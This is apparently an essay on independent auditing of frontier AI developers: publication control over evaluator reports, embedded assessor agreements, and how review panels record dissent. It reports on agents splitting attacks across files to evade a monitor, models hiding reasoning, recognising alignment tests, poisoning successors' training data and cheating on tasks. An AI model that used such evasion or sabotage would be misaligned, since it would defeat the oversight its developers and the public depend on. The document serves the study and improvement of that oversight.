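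Ten years between reviews is far too long for an AI system, but two features of the nuclear reviews would transfer well. Reviewers measure an old system against today's standards, and they examine the combined effect of many changes, which caused the trouble in OpenAI's sycophantic update. A developer could undergo a full review of this kind every two years, say, with lighter audits in between.

### The privacy assessments of Facebook

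The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Facebook in 2011 of deceiving users about privacy. The settlement, which became final in 2012, required an initial outside assessment of Facebook's privacy programme covering six months, then one every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the assessor, subject to the commission's approval. Facebook had to send the commission the initial assessment, but later ones only if the commission asked for them.

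The accounting firm PwC carried out the first three assessments, which covered August 2012 to February 2017. During those years an app built by Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University researcher, collected data on up to 87 million people, by Facebook's estimate. Most had never used the app but were friends of people who had. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook learned of this from The Guardian in December 2015. PwC nevertheless concluded in its assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively throughout.

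The assessments happened roughly on time, but PwC's task was to judge the controls that Facebook had set up and described. For much of the period, Facebook deliberately let apps collect data about users' friends. An assessor could find that the controls worked as described without asking whether this permission was wise, or whether Facebook could tell where the data went afterwards. The order did not require the next round to use a different method.

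In 2019 the commission fined Facebook $5 billion and redesigned the arrangement in a new 20-year order, which took effect in 2020. The main assessments still happen every two years, but the assessor must gather its own facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely primarily on what Facebook's managers say. The assessor also reports every quarter to a board committee on privacy, and the commission can remove it. Facebook must review the privacy risks of new or changed products before launch, and must report within 30 days any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users. The order combines fixed dates with reviews triggered by changes and incidents.

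In May 2023 the commission said that the assessor, using the new method, had found gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy programme serious enough to pose substantial risks to the public. Facebook's owner, by then called Meta, contested the commission's wider case against it. The new order also required more of Facebook than the old one, so some of the gaps may reflect higher standards rather than better assessment. Still, the commission had kept the two-year interval and changed the evidence an assessor must collect, and it received a much more critical report.

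## Who decides what is published

After an auditor finishes auditing a frontier developer, the developer normally reads the draft report before anyone else does. The developer may have good reasons to ask for changes, but it also has a strong interest in looking safe.

### From draft to public version

Suppose the draft contains this sentence: "The company's monitor missed 12 of the 40 attacks we planted, because the agents had split each attack across several files." The company asks for three changes. It wants the auditor to change 12 to 11, because its logs show that the monitor caught one of those attacks. It wants the auditor to leave out how the agents split the attacks, since real attackers could copy the method. And it would prefer "did not immediately flag" to "missed", because "missed" would look bad in a headline.

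The auditor can check the first request against the logs and correct the error. The second keeps a dangerous detail out of the report, and the auditor would treat customers' data or an employee's medical history in much the same way. The third protects only the company's reputation, so the auditor should refuse it unless the new wording is also more accurate. Security requests can be hard to tell from reputational ones, but it helps to ask whether the company would want the same change in a flattering report. If the monitor had caught all 40 attacks, the company might still want to hide the trick, but it wouldn't object to the word "caught".

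The contract largely determines who can change or delay the report at each step:

1. Fact check. The company lists errors in the draft. The auditor should decide which corrections to accept, but a company that answers slowly can hold everything up unless the contract sets a deadline.
2. Confidentiality claims. The company marks what it considers secret. If the auditor disagrees, the company usually wins, because the auditor has signed a confidentiality agreement.
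3. Redaction. The company deletes the secret passages, or the auditor rewrites them in vaguer terms. Either can change how serious a finding looks.
4. Company comments. The company writes a reply. This does little harm if it appears beside the findings, and more if the auditor softens the findings to avoid a hostile reply.
5. Repairs. The company asks for time to fix a weakness before anyone reads about it.
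6. Release. Whoever has the right of final approval can stop the report altogether.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, which include time for repairs. This is reasonable, since publishing an unfixed weakness would help attackers. But some weaknesses take years to fix, and a few may have no fix. Security researchers who find software flaws often give the maker 90 days and then publish whether or not a fix is ready. Auditors need a similar limit so that a company can't suppress a finding by delaying the repair.

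### METR's report on four companies

Until recently, evaluators often needed permission to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research. The same terms made the agreement confidential, so a tester whose report was late or lacked detail might not have been free to explain why. Looser terms in another excerpt lifted confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and let researchers publish results from versions of the technology already available to the public.

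OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy check is harder to justify as a condition of approval than the confidentiality check. A company should point out mistakes, but if it can also block a report it considers mistaken, it has final say over the findings.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, gave companies less control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to a wide range of private information about how it used and monitored AI.

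METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft one week before the planned publication date, as a courtesy. METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments, but the companies had no right to approve the text.

Until a company had approved some of its non-public information for the report, it could drop out for any reason and METR would not tell the public. The private reports came before the approvals, so a company could apparently read METR's view of it before deciding whether to stay.

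Such a rule can mislead readers even if every sentence in the public report is true. Suppose six companies join, three with good monitoring and three with poor, and two of the poor ones leave after reading their private reports. Readers see four companies, three with good monitoring, and conclude that 75 per cent of the industry does this well. The true figure among those METR examined is 50 per cent. There is no sign that any company left the real pilot, but the rule prevents outsiders from checking.

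The possibility of a silent exit also gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient with the companies that stay. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships led it to offer the exit and to set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a customer could not easily use the report to choose the safest one.

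METR stands by its conclusions, and its warning about rogue agents was unflattering to the companies. The companies might also have refused to join without the option to withdraw. For the next round, METR could let companies decline before the work begins and then publish the list of participants, so that any later withdrawal would be public.

### The promises of September and the talks of October

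Control over publication became more important with the new plans for embedded evaluators, because people who work inside a company see far more of its secrets. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence".

In October, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as October 5. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The proposals included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR has since reached agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the second proposal, if it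 survived, presumably applies to individuals rather than whole organizations.

Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, which was its standard practice, and not to approve the full text. It added that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

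The people who described the talks were anonymous, but much of their account fits other evidence. Reuters had seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights in some cases. The companies' promises were also loosely worded, and a company can leave every conclusion unchanged while removing the evidence needed to make it convincing.

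The AI Evaluator Forum had tried to close this gap in its open letter of 18 September. Besides the funding and ownership rules, the letter asks companies to do the following:

- Give evaluators full editorial control.
- Let them describe their methods, their access and the terms of their contract, and keep confidentiality agreements narrow.
- Let them speak to the company's board promptly, without going through management.
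- Finish any redactions within a time limit, and make them only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, personal privacy, security or public safety.
- Give evaluators the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The main strength of the list of grounds for redaction is that it excludes reputation. But it includes intellectual property, which was the companies' stated concern. The letter limits this ground to "critical" interests without specifying who decides which interests are critical. By October, more than 200 researchers had signed the letter.

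Anthropic then published more definite terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The update explains that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company lets evaluators see it and share their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, but withheld customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture.

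METR can publish without approval, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question them in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. Anthropic also plans two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier would have similar publication rights but less information. Those in the lowest tier would do narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

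SecureBio started in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more rights afterward. It makes sense to test a new partner on a small job first, but an evaluator hoping for more rights has a reason to be agreeable, and Anthropic can stop SecureBio from publishing in the meantime.

### When the evidence is the secret

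METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in its November assessment of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The work began before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

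Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would reveal commercial secrets and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

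The safety argument is plausible, but Anthropic's commercial interest supports the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell whether the company would have made them for safety alone. Anthropic would want to protect a valuable research method whatever METR concluded, so asking whether it would also redact a flattering report does not settle the question. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, and a second evaluator with the same access could give them a better reason to. Anthropic could also set a date for releasing the evidence, since a method for speeding up research will probably be worth much less to rivals in two years.

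### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls them pilot assessors. The four assessors differ a good deal in what they may see and publish.

| Assessor | Subject | Time and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with redactions |
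| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Samples of intermediate versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, with redactions |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, tests and results | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Access to internal models and systems, with few details public | Lessons as the work proceeds |

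METR and OpenAI have a preliminary agreement on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope. Transluce may return for about eight weeks in early 2027.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to auditing. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it is weak evidence that outsiders have checked them.

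Apollo's terms are the most detailed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or exposes intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. The same principle applies to redactions. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect the conclusion and readers' ability to judge it.

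Apollo cannot publish information from an interview with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend. Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the logs. If the logs are missing, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. OpenAI has a fair argument for this rule, because one employee can be mistaken and a formal statement makes the company answerable for the facts. But Apollo may talk only to staff whom OpenAI has approved, so a request for confirmation could make it easy to guess which engineer talked. OpenAI's recent firing of three safety employees will probably make engineers even more cautious.

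Employees outside the approved group have even less privacy. If one of them approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Does this meet Altman's pledge?

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the four assessors had very narrow scopes. She said that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the fired employees, said Altman had overpromised and OpenAI wanted to withdraw the promise quietly.

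Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessment team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, and Korbak has an obvious grievance, but the published terms support their main point. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is a central question in most audits.

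OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and seek official statements about things they have learned informally. The company deserves some credit for opening its training records to outsiders when no law required it. Still, the assessors can speak only to approved employees and have no Slack access, which an employee would find very strange, and their access falls well short of what Altman promised.

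Narrow access also makes the assessors' editorial independence less valuable. OpenAI does not need to redact a fact that they never learned, and the report may look complete without it.

Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency" and treats as essential. By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment to mean "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding.

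The agreed plan covered testing and internal use as well as training, which was more than Meinke said Apollo got. But the plan had two stages, so OpenAI may have meant to open the rest later. Either way, the public heard about the problem while the pilot was still under way and Apollo could still press for more. Under the contract terms OpenAI published in 2025, Apollo might have had to keep quiet.

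### Reviews that the government keeps secret

A government reviewer does not depend on a developer for its income, but it can have its own reasons for withholding results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models before release and used to publish some of its findings. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told it to pause its public reports while the government implemented a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on anonymous sources in The Wall Street Journal. The center could continue testing models and sharing results with other agencies.

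The order set up a voluntary process for the government to examine a model up to 30 days before release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that officials had finished the framework for these reviews by August but planned to show it only to participating companies. The order also makes the tests of advanced hacking ability classified.

Officials had become worried that people could use advanced models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. An attacker could learn from a detailed public report which model to use and which of its safeguards are weak. Secrecy also keeps the test questions out of training data. A company may also show the government more if it knows rivals will not read about it.

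These are strong reasons to keep the questions and the worst results secret, but much weaker reasons to hide the framework, which is expected to cover matters such as confidentiality rules and how the government decides which models to review. Without seeing the framework, companies outside the process cannot prepare for it, and allied governments cannot tell whether they would qualify for early access. Security may not have been the only motive for the pause, since some officials thought the order was giving the center's work to a new group.

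The government could publish the framework without the test questions. After each review, it could name the model version, give the review dates and say whether it had withheld any results. These disclosures would not help an attacker much, and without them a developer could advertise a government review that no outsider could confirm.

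## How a disagreement is recorded

An auditor with full control over its report can still publish a verdict that hides a serious dispute among its own staff. Suppose five reviewers estimate the chance that a system will cause serious harm in the next year, and their estimates are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 40 per cent.

### What a single verdict hides

The median of these estimates is 2 per cent and the mean is 9.2 per cent, but neither figure shows that the reviewers disagree. Estimates of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 would have the same median, and estimates of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 10 would have the same mean, though the reviewers within each panel would broadly agree. Forecasters sometimes use the geometric mean of the odds instead, which gives about 3 per cent here and has the same problem.

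The choice of average can also decide the outcome. If the company has promised to hold back any system with a risk above 5 per cent, this system passes if the panel uses the median but fails if it uses the mean. The panel could debate which average to use without asking the fifth reviewer to explain their estimate.

Perhaps the fifth reviewer thinks the company's monitor ignores one group of agents. If a check confirms this, the other four will probably raise their estimates a lot, and if it doesn't, the fifth will probably come down to about 2. The right estimate is then likely to be near 2 or near 40, not 9.2. But perhaps the fifth reviewer distrusts AI companies. No single check would settle that, and readers may want to give the estimate less weight. Readers can't tell which reason applies unless the report gives it along with the number.

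### Voting claim by claim

Panels that vote yes or no can run into a stranger problem. Suppose three reviewers agree that a system is safe if its capabilities are limited and its safeguards work, and unsafe otherwise. They vote like this:

| Reviewer | Are its capabilities limited? | Do its safeguards work? | Is it safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
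| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each claim passes by two votes to one, yet two of the three reviewers reject the conclusion, even though none of them has reasoned badly. List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts, where most of the judges might agree that a contract was valid and most might agree that the defendant's conduct would breach it, but most might still find the defendant not liable.

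With three claims, a group can even reject a proposal unanimously when a majority accepts each claim in its favour. List and Pettit imagine three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Two think the danger is serious, two think the device would work and two think they could bear the loss of pay. But each doubts a different point, so all three vote against buying the device.

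A panel can vote on each claim and derive its verdict from the results, or it can vote on the verdict directly. When safety requires every claim to be true, voting on the claims is more lenient. Anyone who votes "safe" must also accept every claim, so a majority for "safe" guarantees a majority for each claim. But each claim can win a majority even when most members vote against "safe", because different members may reject different claims. A company therefore has a reason to prefer panels that vote only on the claims.

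A cleverer voting rule won't solve this. List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of opinions, as long as each member's own opinions are consistent and complete.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It treats every claim in the same way.
- It always produces a group opinion that settles every question, contains no contradiction and includes whatever follows from it.

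Groups have to give something up to avoid contradictions. They can let one person break deadlocks, or decide some claims first and accept whatever follows. Majority votes are consistent if the number of members is odd and the members fall along a single line, say from trusting to sceptical, so that the yes votes on each claim all come from one end. B and C don't fit on such a line because they doubt different things. Groups can also adopt only claims with very large majorities and leave the rest open. To rule out contradictions among *k* linked claims, the majority must be larger than (*k* − 1)/*k*. With ten claims that means more than 90 per cent, so a panel of five would have to be unanimous on every claim it adopted.

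The dilemma is harder to spot in a long-lived system, because the votes may be months apart. In List and Pettit's example, a political party votes in January to cut taxes, votes in June to spend more on defence, and has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. A panel might similarly find in January that a system's capabilities are limited and in June that its safeguards work. By September the company could cite both findings as proof that the system is safe, although most of the panel never thought it was.

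Panels can avoid this by recording each member's vote on every main claim as well as on the conclusion, whichever set of votes decides the verdict. The next reviewer can then see two things that "unsafe, by two votes to one" would not show. Better safeguards might win B over and produce a majority for "safe", and a more capable model would undermine the votes of both A and B, who had relied on the current model's capabilities being limited.

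Yes-or-no votes need an agreed list of claims, and whoever writes the list has some influence over the result. These votes also hide doubt. A reviewer who is 95 per cent sure of each of ten unrelated claims should be only about 60 per cent sure that all ten are true. Recording probabilities too would help, at least for the most important claims.

### Does disagreement improve a group's judgement?

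A recorded dissent is mainly useful to later readers. Disagreement may also help the panel while it is still deciding, and psychologists have tested whether it does.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, compared sincere dissenters with devil's advocates, people assigned to argue the other side. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives Nemeth's own account of two experiments. In the first, people in groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. All of them favoured a low sum. The messages they saw were scripted. In some groups all the messages agreed, and in others one member argued for a high sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Both kinds of dissenter used the same arguments. When participants listed their thoughts afterwards, those who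 had faced a sincere dissenter had considered both sides more evenly, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had thought of more reasons for their original view.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes the second experiment, which used a management problem to compare a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Only the sincere dissenter led people to suggest more solutions, and more creative ones. Asking someone to play devil's advocate removed this benefit, even when that person was known to believe the arguments.

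Nemeth's account gives no effect sizes. Both experiments measured thoughts and ideas, and a group with more ideas does not necessarily make a better decision.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave groups of three students a task with a right answer, which was to choose the best of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. The researchers divided the information so that each student saw three good and three bad points for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each rival. The students could find the best candidate only by pooling what they knew. In a comparison condition, everyone received all the information from the start.

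| Situation before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Everyone had all the information | 19 of 19 (100 per cent) |
| Divided information, and all favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7 per cent) |
| Divided information, and members favoured different wrong candidates | 12 of 46 (26 per cent) |
| Divided information, and members disagreed but one favoured the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62 per cent) |

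Even a dissenter who was wrong seems to have helped. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and brought up 71 per cent of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent for groups that agreed.

The increase from 7 to 26 per cent is based on small numbers, though. If one more of the 28 groups that agreed had chosen correctly, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The researchers also could not assign students to groups entirely at random, because they needed particular mixtures of opinion. An earlier experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus had found no benefit from disagreement, but at most 15 of its 57 groups had the mixture of opinions its design required.

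Students who know that a puzzle has a right answer are in an easier position than an AI review panel. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports a study of 201 employees and managers rather than students. Real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option.

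Other researchers have had better results with devil's advocates. In the *Uncovering hidden profiles* experiment, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion but had more personal conflict. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a research summary that found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups were less inclined to persist with a losing investment when they had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

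A devil's advocate therefore looks like a useful extra but a poor substitute for members who actually disagree. An AI review panel would do better to appoint some people with different views from the start. If it also assigns someone to object, the record should make that clear, or readers will think the reviewer believed the objection.

In all these experiments, people heard the disagreement before they reached their final answer. A dissent written after the vote can't make the panel think harder. Panels should therefore ask for draft dissents while members can still change their minds.

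### Five forms of dissent

Courts, regulators and other public bodies have developed several ways to put a disagreement on record.

| Form | Where it exists | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate opinion | Justices of the US Supreme Court write their own opinions | Readers get the whole argument | It takes time and skill to write |
| Published vote | The US Federal Reserve names the members who voted against an interest rate decision | Anyone can see at once how divided the group was | It gives little or no reasoning |
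| Footnote | US intelligence agencies have used them in joint assessments | The doubt sits beside the exact claim | People who summarise the report can easily drop it |
| Formal staff objection | Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can file a "differing professional opinion" | It brings in people close to the work | It may stay internal, and it exposes the employee |
| Auditor's statement of disagreement | When a US listed company changes auditors, it must disclose recent disagreements, and the old auditor says whether the account is right | It reveals a dispute between the auditor and the company | It may come only after the auditor has left |

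AI oversight already has practices similar to the last form. METR published its disagreement with Anthropic's risk reports in separate reviews, and Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something an employee said. For a panel, a table of votes with a page or two from each dissenter would probably work best, because busy readers can stop at the table. A footnote to the disputed sentence could point readers to the longer argument.

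### Choices about the rules

A named dissent lets readers check the dissenter's expertise, conflicts of interest and past record. It also makes retaliation easier, a risk OpenAI's employees have had reason to consider since the company fired three of their colleagues. Anonymity offers limited protection on a panel of five, where the other members can often guess who wrote what. The EU's Court of Justice avoids the problem by publishing no votes or dissents. Defenders of this practice often argue that its judges serve renewable terms, and a government might not reappoint a judge who had voted against it. Reviewers with a single fixed term would have less reason to fear being named. It seems reasonable to name panel members, who accept the job knowing the rules, and to let company employees file dissents with their names known only to the panel.

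Anonymity is also useful before a discussion starts. As Collins explains in *Improving deliberation*, participants in the Delphi method first state their opinions and reasons independently and anonymously, then read one another's, sometimes over several rounds. This makes it harder for everyone to defer to the first or most senior speaker. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts almost 90 per cent of verdicts. Some of those majorities were surely right, but a panel that collects written estimates before it meets will at least know what its members thought before they heard from the majority.

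The rules must also specify who may file a dissent. Allowing only panel members to file would keep the record short, but the junior tester who ran an experiment may know its weaknesses better than anyone on the panel. Company engineers know still more, though some of them will have grudges. The panel could accept a dissent from anyone who worked on the review or gave evidence to it, if they identify the claim they dispute and give a reason. It should reject only filings that don't do this. If it could also reject filings it thought were wrong, few dissents would be recorded.

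Dissenters need the same evidence as the majority. Otherwise the majority can easily dismiss them, and they may be wrong because of something they never saw. The pilot experiment suggests how much this matters, since every group with full information chose correctly, compared with 35 per cent of the groups whose information was divided. Equal access also means that more people learn the company's secrets. If the company won't allow it, the report should list who saw what.

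If the majority must answer each dissent, it has to read the dissent properly, and next year's reviewer can judge how good the answer was. But a dissenter could hold up the report by filing dozens of objections, and the majority could give them all the same bland answer. A length limit and a deadline prevent the delay. Bland answers are harder to prevent, though requiring the majority to name the evidence that would change its mind may help.

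The record also has to be permanent, or a company could wait until a critic's term ended and ask the successor to remove the objection. Reviewers may hesitate to dissent if a mistaken objection will stay on record for years, so they should be able to add a dated note that withdraws it and explains why, while the original stays in place. An opinion piece in Financial Express argues that even when the details are too dangerous to publish, the evaluator should record that a material disagreement exists.

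A dissent can stay on the record permanently without anyone looking at it again, so the reviewer who put the risk at 40 per cent could ask for a new vote in six months, or sooner if the monitor misses more than 5 out of 100 planted attacks. Those misses would give the panel something new to discuss, but somebody has to track them, and the company may control the data. A fixed date requires no tracking, but the panel may meet and find that nothing has changed. Using whichever comes first takes little more work than using only one of them.

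### Objections to publishing dissent

A divided report can blur responsibility. If three reviewers call a system safe and two disagree, the company can follow whichever side it likes and later blame the panel for being unclear. The panel can prevent most of this by issuing one official conclusion, which the dissent does not alter. Named votes then show who was responsible more clearly than a unanimous text that two members privately rejected. Dissenters may also feel they have done their duty by objecting and stop pressing for a repair. Setting a date to reopen the question helps a little.

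Partisans will also quote dissents selectively. A campaigner can print "40 per cent chance of serious harm" on a poster and leave out the other four estimates. A company can do the same with the one reviewer who liked its product, and might try to get a friendly reviewer onto the panel. Rules on conflicts of interest make that harder, and publishing all the votes together makes a misleading quotation easier to expose, but neither will stop selective quotation. Suppressing a dissent is not a reliable protection either, because it may leak to a newspaper and appear without the majority's reply.

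Some people enjoy being the only dissenter. A reviewer who predicts disaster every year loses little when nothing happens and seems prescient when something does. Terzian (2024) points out that even devil's advocacy, which philosophers usually treat as a virtue, can be abused. Posturing becomes riskier if each dissent must include a prediction that others can check. One quiet year would not discredit an estimate of a 40 per cent annual risk, but if that estimate were correct, five quiet years in a row would have only about an 8 per cent chance of happening. The majority's estimate of 2 per cent is much harder to test this way, so both sides should also make predictions about more frequent events, such as how many planted attacks the monitor misses.

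There is better evidence that publicity makes people less frank. The Federal Reserve's interest rate committee already published its votes when it agreed in 1993 to release meeting transcripts with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in a 2008 study that members then became less willing to voice disagreement in the meetings. AI review panels should probably publish final votes and reasons but keep the discussion private, so that members can raise a doubt and drop it without embarrassment. The chair's manner matters too. According to *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups*, groups can get more out of dissent when their members feel accepted, and ground rules for discussion can help them feel that way.

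## Published disagreements in reviews of AI systems

The fullest public record of disagreement about particular AI systems comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR published the first review in October 2025 and at least four more by November 2026. In the first three, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the size of the risk but disputed parts of its argument.

METR splits each Anthropic risk report into its main claims and rates each claim on how clearly Anthropic presented the evidence, how well the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. It calls a problem "minor" if it is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion, "significant" if it casts real doubt on a claim but does not overturn the conclusion, and "critical" if it probably overturns the conclusion. It found no critical problems in the first three reviews. Readers can see which claims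 METR doubted, but not whether its reviewers disagreed with one another, because METR gives each rating as an organisation.

### The pilot report on Opus 4

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not quite negligible risk of sabotage. They defined sabotage as harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

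According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic let METR see the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team, and samples of data from Anthropic's alignment tests. METR also asked Anthropic to fill in a checklist of assumptions behind the report's argument. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad reasoning from a monitor. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

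METR wanted to compare the checklist with the beliefs of employees who had not seen the company's answers. It managed to interview only one before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistency. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not have been reliable with a company that was trying to game the review.

METR agreed that each of the nine routes contributed little risk, but had three significant objections. It thought that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals almost by instinct, without writing anything down, and that the model might recognise alignment tests more often than Anthropic allowed for. It also wanted to know how Anthropic had decided that some kinds of sabotage were too complex for the model, since poisoning training data could be fairly easy at a company that took few precautions. METR still agreed with the conclusion, mainly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

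An earlier draft of the review raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, the published review raised 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, some of them new. It does not list the issues dropped from the draft, so a later reviewer cannot check how well Anthropic dealt with them.

### Sabotage by Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic again described the risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible, this time for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* drew on the unredacted text, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found Anthropic's five redactions reasonable, though it thought the company could have published part of one passage with little downside. Anthropic had also made the redacted text available to its technical employees, so critics inside the company could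 check the same evidence.

METR agreed with the overall conclusion but had two major disagreements with the argument. One concerned the alignment tests, because METR expected the model to recognise many of the scenarios as artificial and knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR had counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with 5 for the previous model, though it had not searched for cheating in quite the same way for both. Tests that miss mild misbehaviour may also miss something worse. METR therefore rated itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company.

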